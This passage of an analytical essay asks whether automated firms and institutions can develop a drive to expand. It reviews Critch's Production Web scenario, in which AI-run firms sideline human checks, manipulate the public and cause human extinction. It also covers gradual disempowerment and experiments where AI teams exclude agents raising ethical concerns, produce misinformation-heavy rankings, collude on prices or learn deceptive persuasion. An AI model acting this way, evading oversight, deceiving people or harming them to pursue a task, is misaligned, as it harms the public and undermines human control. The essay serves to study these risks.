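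Debt doesn't necessarily force firms to expand, even though borrowers have to repay more than they borrowed. Suppose the only lender in a village has lent the baker £1,000 at 5% interest, so the baker owes £50 a year. If the lender spends that £50 on bread, the baker can use it to pay the next year's interest, and neither the debt nor the bakery has to grow. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that an economy can pay interest without growing as long as creditors spend enough of what they receive. They also reject the argument that growth is needed because banks keep part of their interest as capital and so drain money from circulation. They reject it because, in the models behind it, banks add to their capital even when their lending doesn't grow, with no theory of why they would.

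This answer depends on lenders choosing to spend their interest. An automated fund with a standing instruction to lend out all its interest would never buy the bread. The baker could then pay only by borrowing the £50 back, and his debt would grow by 5% a year. The fund's program would not need to be designed to value wealth, but the pressure would come from its instruction rather than from interest itself.

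The need for profit is the second possible reason firms must expand. The Marxian economist Richard Smith argued that firms must "grow or die", because specialization makes them seek new markets, larger firms have lower costs, and shareholders demand growth. The ecological economist Philip Lawn replied that specialization and size bring diminishing benefits, and that a firm can also raise its profits by improving its product or cutting its costs. In his view, firms must "profit or die". Richters and Siemoneit agree that profit doesn't require growth, since a firm can make the same profit every year and pay all of it to its owners.

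Richters and Siemoneit (2019), in *Growth imperatives*, find a growth imperative in new technology. Joseph Schumpeter had complained that Marx never properly explained why capitalists must accumulate, and he thought the reason was innovation. A rival with a better product or a cheaper process threatens a firm's existence, not just some of its profit. Richters and Siemoneit add that energy is cheap compared with labour, so the cheaper process usually replaces workers with machines, and competitors then have to buy machines too. They call the result a "systematic necessity to net invest", which means that firms must invest more than it takes to replace worn-out equipment.

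Governments reinforce the process. When machines put people out of work, governments collect less tax and spend more on benefits. Richters and Siemoneit think that states therefore depend directly on high employment, and on growth only because there seems to be no other practical way to get it. Many governments subsidize innovation to create jobs, and that innovation gives firms more labour-saving machines to buy.

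### When investing means growing

Suppose a firm makes 100,000 units a year at a cost of £1.00 each and sells them for £1.10. Its rivals keep improving their methods, which cuts the market price by 5% a year. If the firm changes nothing, its price falls to about £1.05 after one year and £0.99 after two, at which point it loses money on every unit.

The firm can avoid this by buying an upgrade each year that cuts its own costs by 5% too. It now has to invest, but it doesn't yet have to grow. It could keep making 100,000 units with better equipment, and its sales would even fall, from £110,000 to about £99,300 after two years.

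Whether the firm also has to grow depends on what the upgrades cost. If each one costs a flat £6,000, however much the firm produces, it has to. The profit on each unit falls along with the price, and after ten years selling 100,000 units no longer earns enough to pay for the next upgrade. In the table, the surplus is what the firm earns before paying for that year's upgrade.

| Year | Price | Profit per unit without upgrades | Surplus on 100,000 units with upgrades | Units needed to pay for an upgrade |
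|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.10 | £0.10 | £10,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | £1.045 | £0.045 | £9,500 | 63,200 |
| 2 | £0.993 | −£0.007 | £9,025 | 66,500 |
| 10 | £0.659 | −£0.341 | £5,987 | 100,200 |
| 20 | £0.394 | −£0.606 | £3,585 | 167,400 |

By year 20 the firm has to make two-thirds more units than it did at the start to break even. If the upgrades instead start at 6p per unit and that cost falls at the same rate as the price, the firm can survive at any size. If the cost stays at 6p, the firm fails after about ten years, and growing doesn't help because every unit loses money.

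Competition in technology forces a firm to grow only when keeping up has a large fixed cost. Software often has one, because a firm can pay once to develop a program and then use it for any number of customers. A firm that rents an AI model and pays for each use would face less of this pressure.

Richters and Siemoneit go further and say that most firms, except those in niches, have to grow in the long run to make any profit. They cite research in which firms that innovated grew faster than firms that did not, regardless of industry or size. But innovators could grow faster even if growth were optional, because a firm with a better product tends to attract customers. The research does not show whether an innovator that stayed small would have failed.

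Simple pricing rules could start a competition for size between automated firms. Suppose two firms have the same running costs, each spend £6,000 a year on upgrades, and set prices that just cover their costs. The firm that sells 150,000 units a year adds 4p to the price of each unit to pay for upgrades, while the firm that sells 100,000 adds 6p. Buyers move to the cheaper firm, which can then charge even less, although neither firm's pricing program represents growth as a goal.

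However, neither firm has a drive to expand. If a fire cut the larger firm's sales to 60,000 and its customers moved to the rival, the damaged firm would have to add 10p per unit while the rival added about 3p, and the damaged firm would keep shrinking. The market still tends towards one dominant firm, but which firm dominates can change. As with the firms that reinvested at different rates, this tendency belongs to the population of firms, not to any one firm.

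For the market as a whole to grow, people must also buy more. In *Growth imperatives as a conflict between efficiency and justice*, Siemoneit argues that a growth imperative affecting only firms would soon die out if consumers were unwilling to buy. He argues that households face a similar pressure, because goods that save time or money start as conveniences and become hard to live without.

### The Production Web

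In 2021 Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, imagined a far larger race among automated firms. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several versions of a story called the Production Web. In the first, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let the software direct their staff. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

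Automated firms can negotiate faster than firms run by people. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and together with highly automated manufacturers they can supply everything they need. One firm builds a self-improving version of the automation software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced their workers with machines and given the workers generous retirement packages. The firms also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, leaving regulators without a paper trail.

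People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to bring an antitrust case based on harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are a danger, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then varies the roles in the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep the firms as customers, while governments demand reports on how the firms' spending will benefit society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence.

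### What keeps the process going

Critch counts the Production Web as a robust agent-agnostic process because its outcome doesn't depend on who does what. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

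Critch argues that a process this robust probably has a control loop, a feedback that corrects departures from its course. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Firms that keep slower methods lose business until they automate or disappear, whichever jobs are automated first. He recommends acting on both the agents and the loop. Developers could give AI systems strong preferences against sidelining people, and governments or industries could make competition less intense. He also thinks some robust processes are good for society.

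An agent-agnostic process can still depend on agents with goals. In the restaurant example, the distracted walker catches up only if she still wants dinner. The Production Web also has such agents. Its owners want profits, and its software has objectives that come from training on productive business practices. In the fastest version, the growth is planned. Self-running organizations place favourable news stories to discourage opposition. Three of them cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and agree to divide the planet to avoid a war.

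A story also can't show that a process is robust, because its writer decides how every version ends. One reviewer who otherwise admired the post questioned its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Winter had similar doubts about how quickly competition eliminates firms.

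### Institutions that stop needing people

The Production Web becomes deadly when firms no longer depend on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this point to economies, cultures and states in general. All three serve people's interests to some extent, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues say the influence that comes from this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

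In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy what firms sell mainly because they do work that someone will pay for. If AI did that work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what those people need.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which machines that replaced them might not do.

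Culture depends on people too. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but it tends to disappear if it destroys its followers' communities. This limit would weaken if AI systems could sustain an idea without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then produce similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The character had no plan to spread. Developers now usually adjust their models to prevent it from appearing.

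Competition pushes firms and states to replace people. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Employers and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and share the money among citizens. Citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer relied on taxing their income.

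This argument mainly describes the loss of a limit on growth. A firm that needs workers and customers has to keep them alive and fairly content, but losing that need wouldn't make it expand. Something else, such as competition, would have to drive the expansion. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence without any deliberate action by AI systems if "individuals and institutions" follow their local incentives. But those individuals still want things such as profit or security, so the process would still involve agents.

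### Where would a loyal firm go wrong?

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the firms' software would do this to its owners. If every firm used AI that reliably served its shareholders, he argued, the firms would still automate, trade quickly and produce efficiently. But they would eventually use the proceeds as their shareholders wished, and shareholders don't want to suffocate. He asked at what point one of these firms would spend its resources against their interests, and why its automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board. Christiano concluded that the story requires AI systems that fail to serve the people they work for, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, made much the same objection.

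Christiano also doubted that concern for people would be much of a handicap. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth's growth rate is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%. On the same assumption, though, someone who saved only 33% would lose more than 99% of their share. The outcome therefore depends on how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought this would cost very little relative to the size of such an economy, while Critch thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on.

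Critch's main reply described how a board might lose control. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so the board can check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them, even if the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but no one negotiates an agreement. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining between companies. Christiano still called it misalignment, because the software keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what its members really want.

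Much of this disagreement depends on how much the human checks cost. In the earlier example, the firm has 3.5p per unit left in its first year after paying for an upgrade, so it could afford checks at 1p per unit but not at 5p.

Another commenter questioned Christiano's premise, arguing that real firms usually try to raise their share price, which is different from serving their shareholders. A shareholder may also be a customer the firm exploits, a neighbour it poisons, or a part-owner of a rival it ruins. This is a good reason not to rely on shareholders for protection, but it does not support the case for an agentless drive, because managers who plan to raise a share price have a goal.

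Governments could also step in. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China produced a large part of the world's output, and that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger in time to agree on limits. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until it caused human extinction this century. In a 2024 passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result. Both figures are personal judgements rather than results from a model that others could check.

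### Resistance and reversal

The public might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that reinforces the risk but not feedback that would slow or reverse it. Jedlička also objects that they treat people as onlookers who let technology reshape their society.

He first points out that people act on their expectations. A financially sound bank can fail because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing jobs or control to AI could change what happens long before AI can take either. People also organize. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

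Jedlička expects different countries to take different paths, partly because of their institutions. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and social security than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy. A single political decision can also set a technology's direction for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. He therefore doubts that any loss of human influence would be as uniform as in the gradual scenarios.

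Some of his mechanisms could create either support for AI or opposition to it. People whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend them, while people who lose their jobs may form a movement against them. Some users may become attached to AI companions, and others may resent systems that seem to limit their freedom.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change, caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, that is powerful enough to redirect AI's development. The prediction that AI will soon overtake humanity could then turn out to be false because it led people to prevent that outcome.

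Part of this criticism is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check, and give reasons such attempts could backfire. They also discuss protest, which they expect AI-assisted policing to make less effective. But they say little about how political movements form or win, and Jedlička is right that this makes their scenario look smoother than history usually is.

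Jedlička's own examples are weak evidence that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before an upheaval interrupts it, and that a government that crushes a revolt may end up stronger. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

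Firms' dependence on people also affects when resistance could work. A strike hurts a firm only while the firm needs its workers, so workers have more bargaining power before automation than after it. Consumers could still refuse to buy from automated firms, and voters could still demand limits on them, but this would work only if consumers had money to spend and the government responded to voters.

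### Which steps need an agent?

Some steps in these arguments would work with nothing but tools and rules, and others require somebody, or some program, to pursue a goal.

| Step | Can tools and rules do it? |
|---|---|
| Prices fall as rivals' costs fall | Yes, if pricing programs follow costs |
| A firm adopts cheaper software | Yes, with a rule to buy the cheapest option that works |
| Firms that fall behind close | Yes, because they run out of money |
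| Large fixed costs favour big firms | Yes, if customers choose the lowest price |
| Managers hand over decisions to software | Partly, because someone has to grant the authority |
| Countries relax rules to attract firms | Not as described, because officials want the benefits |
| Firms win over the public and defend their factories | No, because this requires planning |

The steps that tools can carry out are enough to make firms automate, and to make a few of them large if keeping up has high fixed costs. They aren't enough to produce the ending of the Production Web, in which firms defend themselves against people who want to stop them. Richters and Siemoneit describe one form of protection that requires no planning by the firm. Governments rescue some banks because their collapse would damage the whole economy. A large automated bank would benefit from such a rescue even if none of its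 programs had planned for one, although the officials who arranged it would be acting deliberately.

Firms could also lose human checks less deliberately than in Critch's account. Suppose a firm uses a program that removes any step that adds to costs without adding to sales. A monthly board meeting to review the software's decisions adds only to costs, so the program would remove it. The board could prevent this by exempting the meeting, but the firm's rivals would then have slightly lower costs.

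## What do experiments with AI organizations show?

In one experiment with teams of AI agents, some agents raised ethical concerns about a client's request. Their teammates shut them out of the work by no longer emailing them, although nobody had told the teammates to do this. Groups of AI systems have also behaved in ways that no one specified in several other recent experiments. If such a group began to gather resources when none of its parts aimed to, that would be strong evidence for an agentless drive.

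### Single agents and teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organization as several language models that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team gave the same 12 tasks to AI organizations and to single agents running the same model.

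Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another about a client's request and a communication director wrote the final proposal. Shen and colleagues based each request on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so that the client could profit from conduct the agency had alleged to be unlawful. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them.

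An AI software team did the other two tasks. A project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. One task was to write a program that recommends the 50 news articles likely to get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

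A panel of language models graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for what Shen and colleagues call ethics. The ethics score measures how well a proposal follows Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, not how ethical it is in general.

With Claude Opus 4.1 in every role, the organizations did better than the single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, their average ethics score was 2.92 points lower. This was partly because single agents refused more requests, and refusals received nearly full marks for ethics. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

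In one task, a bank wanted to earn 25% more from consumer lending. It noted that its most profitable customers brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, because they extended their loans or incurred late fees. These customers often came from poorer households and certain minority communities. One single AI agent refused to target them and suggested clearer loans and financial education. An AI organization proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also planned paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators. The graders gave the single agent 2 for business and 7 for ethics, and gave the organization 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

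Language models may rate cautiously worded proposals too highly, so Shen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers' ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organizations, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 for the language models' ratings of the same proposals. The gap in the human ratings was somewhat smaller but in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how much people would disagree.

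### How the teams lost a constraint

Shen and colleagues traced much of the gap to the way the teams divided their work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did their part without considering what it was for. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misinformation they seemed to contain. Of the articles the team's system recommended, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent and the task's limit of 5%. The team's recommendations got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

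The consultancy's correspondence made the problem worse. Agents working on the proposal stopped writing to those who refused and kept forwarding material to those who contributed. The communication director therefore received mostly contributions and was less likely to refuse the request. This resembles selection among firms, except that it acts on messages. A pipeline of tools could have a similar effect if it passed on only complete outputs. If one of the flood-insurance fund's forecasting models returned "not enough data", for example, the funding bid would use only the other models' forecasts.

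Shen and colleagues report that simple review did not close the gap. This may be because reviewers in the transcripts tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One agent had written a fairly balanced ranking program, yet approved a colleague's strategy for maximizing misinformation. If a sub-task leaves out a constraint, tests written for that sub-task will probably leave it out too. But the transcripts only explain particular failures, and don't show how much a reviewer with the full task and the power to block the result would have helped.

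Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar loss of information in a simulated company dealing with an outage. Each agent updated the company's record based on what a colleague had written, and each edit made sense for that agent's role. By round six the record no longer mentioned the cause of the outage, although all five agents had received decisive evidence in round five. The billing system also did not register that the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a credit and a review.

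If an organization's structure alone caused the ethics gap, the gap should persist with a different model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much lower the organizations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
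|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two settings, which suggests it had depended on something about the older model. In the news task the gap stayed the same, even though both single agents and teams behaved better than before. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps, but two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

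Changing how the agents were connected had less effect than changing the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with hierarchical, flat or random structures, and found that structure made little difference. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. All five models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the gap in teams of today's models.

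### An organization built to check itself

Dividing up work and information may also make a group more reliable. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that writes documents using agents that are deliberately given different information. A Composer drafts a text from source documents, and a Corroborator checks its claims against those sources. A Critic then judges whether the text is clear and complete without seeing the sources, as an ordinary reader would. The Critic has no function for opening them, so it couldn't read them even if another agent instructed it to.

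A draft reaches the Critic only if the Corroborator finds support for every claim, and it is finished only when the Critic scores it at least 85 out of 100. Waites reports that 327 of 474 writing projects were completed. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and found at least one unsupported claim in 52% of them. Among 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points, or 79%, between the first and last drafts.

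In one case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes for the review, and the Corroborator rejected them. Its second attempt asked for clarification and was also rejected. The third turned the search results into an accurate bibliography, which was not what the user had asked for, and the Critic gave it a score of 28. The Composer then refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85. No one had told it to refuse, but the two checks had made refusal the highest-scoring option so far.

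These results are consistent with a whole that is more reliable than its parts, but they do not establish it. A coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites sees as a sign of real quality control. Scores rose partly because the rules keep a project going until its score is high enough. In the paper, which the system itself drafted, Waites acknowledges that there was no controlled comparison with other designs, that every agent used the same family of models, and that people supervised the work throughout.

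Still, the design suggests why objections failed in Shen and colleagues' consultancy. The consultants could finish a proposal without the agents who objected, but the Composer cannot bypass the Corroborator by leaving it off an email. The Corroborator also has the evidence it needs to judge the draft's claims. In an institution made of tools, a rule that every new insurance policy must protect farms would be the same kind of check.

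### High prices without an agreement

Markets also produce results that no participant specified. In the best-known experiment with pricing algorithms, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*) had simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

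Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. Here the situation *s* is the set of recent prices, and the action *a* is the price the program charges next. After each period, the program updates one entry in its table:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

In this formula, π is the profit just earned, and the last term is the value of the best action *a*′ in the new situation *s*′. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose a price has an estimated value of 100 and earns a profit of 20, and the best next action is worth 110. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, the estimate rises to 102.45. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random.

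The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below the monopoly price. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Nobody had programmed this punishment. The effect was weaker with three or four firms, but still substantial. Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of periods, although prices began to rise much earlier.

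This pattern clearly returns after a disturbance, which is part of the test for a drive. But the pattern is in prices rather than in a firm's size. Each program also chooses its prices by their expected effect on its own profit, so by the definition used for the fund, these programs are very simple agents.

Calvano and colleagues also mention research on "collusion by mistake", which comes closer to a system of tools. Suppose two shops raise their prices by 10% at the same time. Each loses few customers, because the other is no cheaper. A program that ignores the other shop's price will estimate that higher prices drive away few customers, and may recommend keeping them. This forecasting error can keep prices high even if neither program has a strategy of punishing price cuts. But the shops still need a rule for turning the forecast into a price, and that rule would normally be to choose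 the most profitable one.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field research on German petrol stations in local markets with two competing firms. Profit margins rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The increase therefore seems to depend on how the two programs interact.

The newest experiments show that high prices depend heavily on the kind of program and how a firm uses it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a tougher market, in which two firms sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one. They tested seven standard learning programs in all 28 pairings, including each program against a copy of itself. After ten million periods, 25 of the pairings had reached competitive prices. In one of the other three, two copies of a program that favours options with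 uncertain but possibly high rewards kept prices near the maximum.

Bichler and colleagues then tested language models. When the models saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period, they could keep prices high. When they saw summaries of past results and chose a mix of prices for many periods at a time, competition between them pushed prices down. The way a firm connects a model to the market can therefore change the result, but the two arrangements differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

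According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are also harder to sustain if some sellers care less than others about future profit. High profits do not always require expansion. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment in which profit-seeking firms run by language models divided a market without communicating directly, each specializing in certain goods.

### Messages that win an audience

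Of these experiments, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) most resembles tools under selection. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning message and discarded the losing one. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

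The trained models usually won more often, but they also became less truthful or more inflammatory, even when explicitly told to stick to the facts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

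Real people, like the simulated audiences, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to those it wrote before training, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Most types of harmful content were still fairly rare, however. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales, for example, rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

The models in El and Zou's experiment only drafted messages and did not choose among them. But training a model on winning messages may teach it to prefer winning, and the same could happen to a bid-writing program trained on past grants. That program might learn to enlarge the insurance fund by exaggerating flood risks. The experiment did not test this, because winning a comparison changed what the model learned but did not increase its budget for the next round.

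### No evidence yet of a drive to expand

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Shen and colleagues to argue that well-behaved AI systems can form harmful groups, including through competition and the way resources flow between the systems. This may be right, but Shen and colleagues deliberately studied cooperation, and their teams didn't compete for resources. The consultancy found better ways for a client to make money but acquired none itself.

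The other experiments have similar limits. Their components were mostly agents, and the experimenters supplied the goals, such as earning a profit or completing a proposal. The unexpected results were lost constraints, high prices and false claims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes an earlier warning that groups of agents might develop goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". None of these experiments found such a goal directed at growth.

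Two other simulations initially appear closer to showing a drive to expand. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025), an agricultural institution and an environmental one, both run by language models, shared a budget and built up large surpluses. A user who observed the simulation thought the policy targets were too low for the institutions to need all their money, which is a simpler explanation than hoarding.

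In the other simulation, AI agents wrote laws for a group that shared a limited resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reproduces one law that limited each member's catch to "enable expansion" of the population. The law could not achieve this because the game had no population growth. The example still shows that an AI system can add a goal of growth that its task did not include. But an agent wrote that goal into the law, so any resulting growth would have been planned.

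### A direct test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which an organization is built entirely from non-agentic tools and the experimenter varies its structure to see whether a drive to expand emerges. *Growth of a tree with allocations rules* (2020) comes closest, with a computer model of a growing, branching network. One rule gave more resources to productive branches, and the other gave each branch resources according to how much its maintenance required. Once the branches became unequal, the choice of rule strongly affected how the network grew, while random disturbances had little effect. The branches had no goals, but growth was already built into the model, so the model cannot show that an allocation rule would create a tendency to grow.

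*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research system in which funding determines which researchers can stay active. Experimenters can change the institution's rules without changing how the researchers make decisions. A direct test of whether institutions built from non-agentic tools acquire a drive to expand could use the same design, with tools in place of the researchers.

The insurance fund would suit such an experiment. It would need programs for forecasting, pricing, accounting and filling in funding bids, and another to list new kinds of property to insure. Before starting, the experimenters would define what insuring farms requires, so that they could not decide afterwards what counts as excess. They would also check that no program prefers a larger fund. For example, they could tell the forecasting model that high forecasts bring in more money, and exclude it if its forecasts then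 rise.

Half of the runs would use the accounting rule described earlier, which gives each activity as much money next year as it brought in this year. In the other half, each activity would receive the same amount as the year before. In year 10, the experimenters would halve the cottage budget in some runs and replace the forecasting model in others. They would then do the same for each of the other parts in turn.

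Suppose that spending on holiday cottages starts at £5,000 and each pound spent brings in £1.10. If the accounting rule is what makes this spending grow, the experimenters should see roughly these amounts in year 20:

| Change in year 10 | With the accounting rule | With last year's budget repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | £33,600 | £5,000 |
| Halve the cottage budget | £16,800 | £2,500 |
| Replace the forecasting model | £33,600 | £5,000 |

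Under the accounting rule, the cottage budget would be about £13,000 just before the cut and would pass that level again eight years later. If a quirk of the old forecasting model had caused the growth instead, replacing the model would leave spending near £13,000.

Further runs could separate the effect of the accounting rule from the effect of having more money. Each new fund would receive the same total budget every year as a partner fund that used the rule, but would always spend 5% of it on cottages. If cottage spending grew just as much in the new funds, extra money would be enough to explain the growth. If it grew much less, the link between past income and future budgets would be the more likely cause.

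The predictions in the table depend on cottages being profitable, and an experiment with that assumption built in would prove very little. A separate team should therefore create many simulated markets, including some in which only farm insurance is profitable. If each new kind of property has an independent 10% chance of being profitable, a fund that tries three kinds would find at least one profitable kind in 27% of markets, while a fund that tries 30 would find one in 96%. The experimenters should report how often the fund expands beyond its task, and by how much, across all the markets.

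Some runs should also include an agent instructed to enlarge the fund, to check that the experiment can detect planned growth. The tools should ideally be ordinary statistical models, because a language model that reads a funding bid might infer that somebody wants the money. A second version could use language models to see whether this matters. Even that version need not be expensive, since all 474 of Waites's projects cost less than $150 to run.

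## Is there really no agent, or one left uncounted?

Even if somebody ran this experiment and the fund recovered from every cut, a sceptic could say that the experimenters had overlooked an agent. People might have supplied the goal of growth through the rules they wrote, the fund as a whole might be an agent, or one of its tools might have become one.

### People who supply the planning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI systems could threaten humanity's survival if they combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, meaning an accurate understanding of what gaining or losing power would lead to. But people could supply the planning and awareness, so a catastrophe could happen even if the software had no agency. For example, an intelligence agency could have a tool that is extremely good at breaking into computer networks but never sets itself a goal. Officials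 would decide whom to attack and when to hide, and the tool would carry out each step. Stuxnet, the program that the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, depended on people in this way.

An objection is that the officials and the tool together have all three properties, so they form an agent. One reply is that it still matters that people do the planning, not the tool. Police and access controls can stop people, people have to send the tool instructions that others might detect, and one person can direct only so many tools at once. That is a good reason to treat the two dangers differently, but the expansion still isn't agentless, because the officials plan it.

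People set up the insurance fund, though nobody directs it from step to step. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that people can be responsible for what an organization or AI system does if they knowingly carried it out, authorized it or designed the system. The ministry's officials authorized the budget rule, and engineers designed the programs. To show that these people also supplied the goal, a sceptic would need evidence that they wanted the fund to grow.

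Delegation can go wrong without such a wish. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide delegation into working out what one wants, conveying it, and having someone or something act on it. The officials conveyed their goal badly by counting policies instead of protected farms, and the resulting growth was not itself the goal.

This could change once the officials notice the growth. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer learns that his recommendation system is increasing political polarization and leaves it running. He tolerates the polarization but need not want it. Officials who noticed the fund's growth and did nothing would be in a similar position. But if they kept the rule because a larger fund gave them more influence, growth would have become their goal, even though the code hadn't changed. One could test for this by offering them a rule that protected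 farms equally well but kept the fund small. Officials who merely tolerated the growth would have little reason to refuse.

### Goals that no member holds

The institution might also have a goal of its own. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit defended this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). In List's version, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. The pedestrians on a street don't, and workers on strike don't form a group agent just by acting together.

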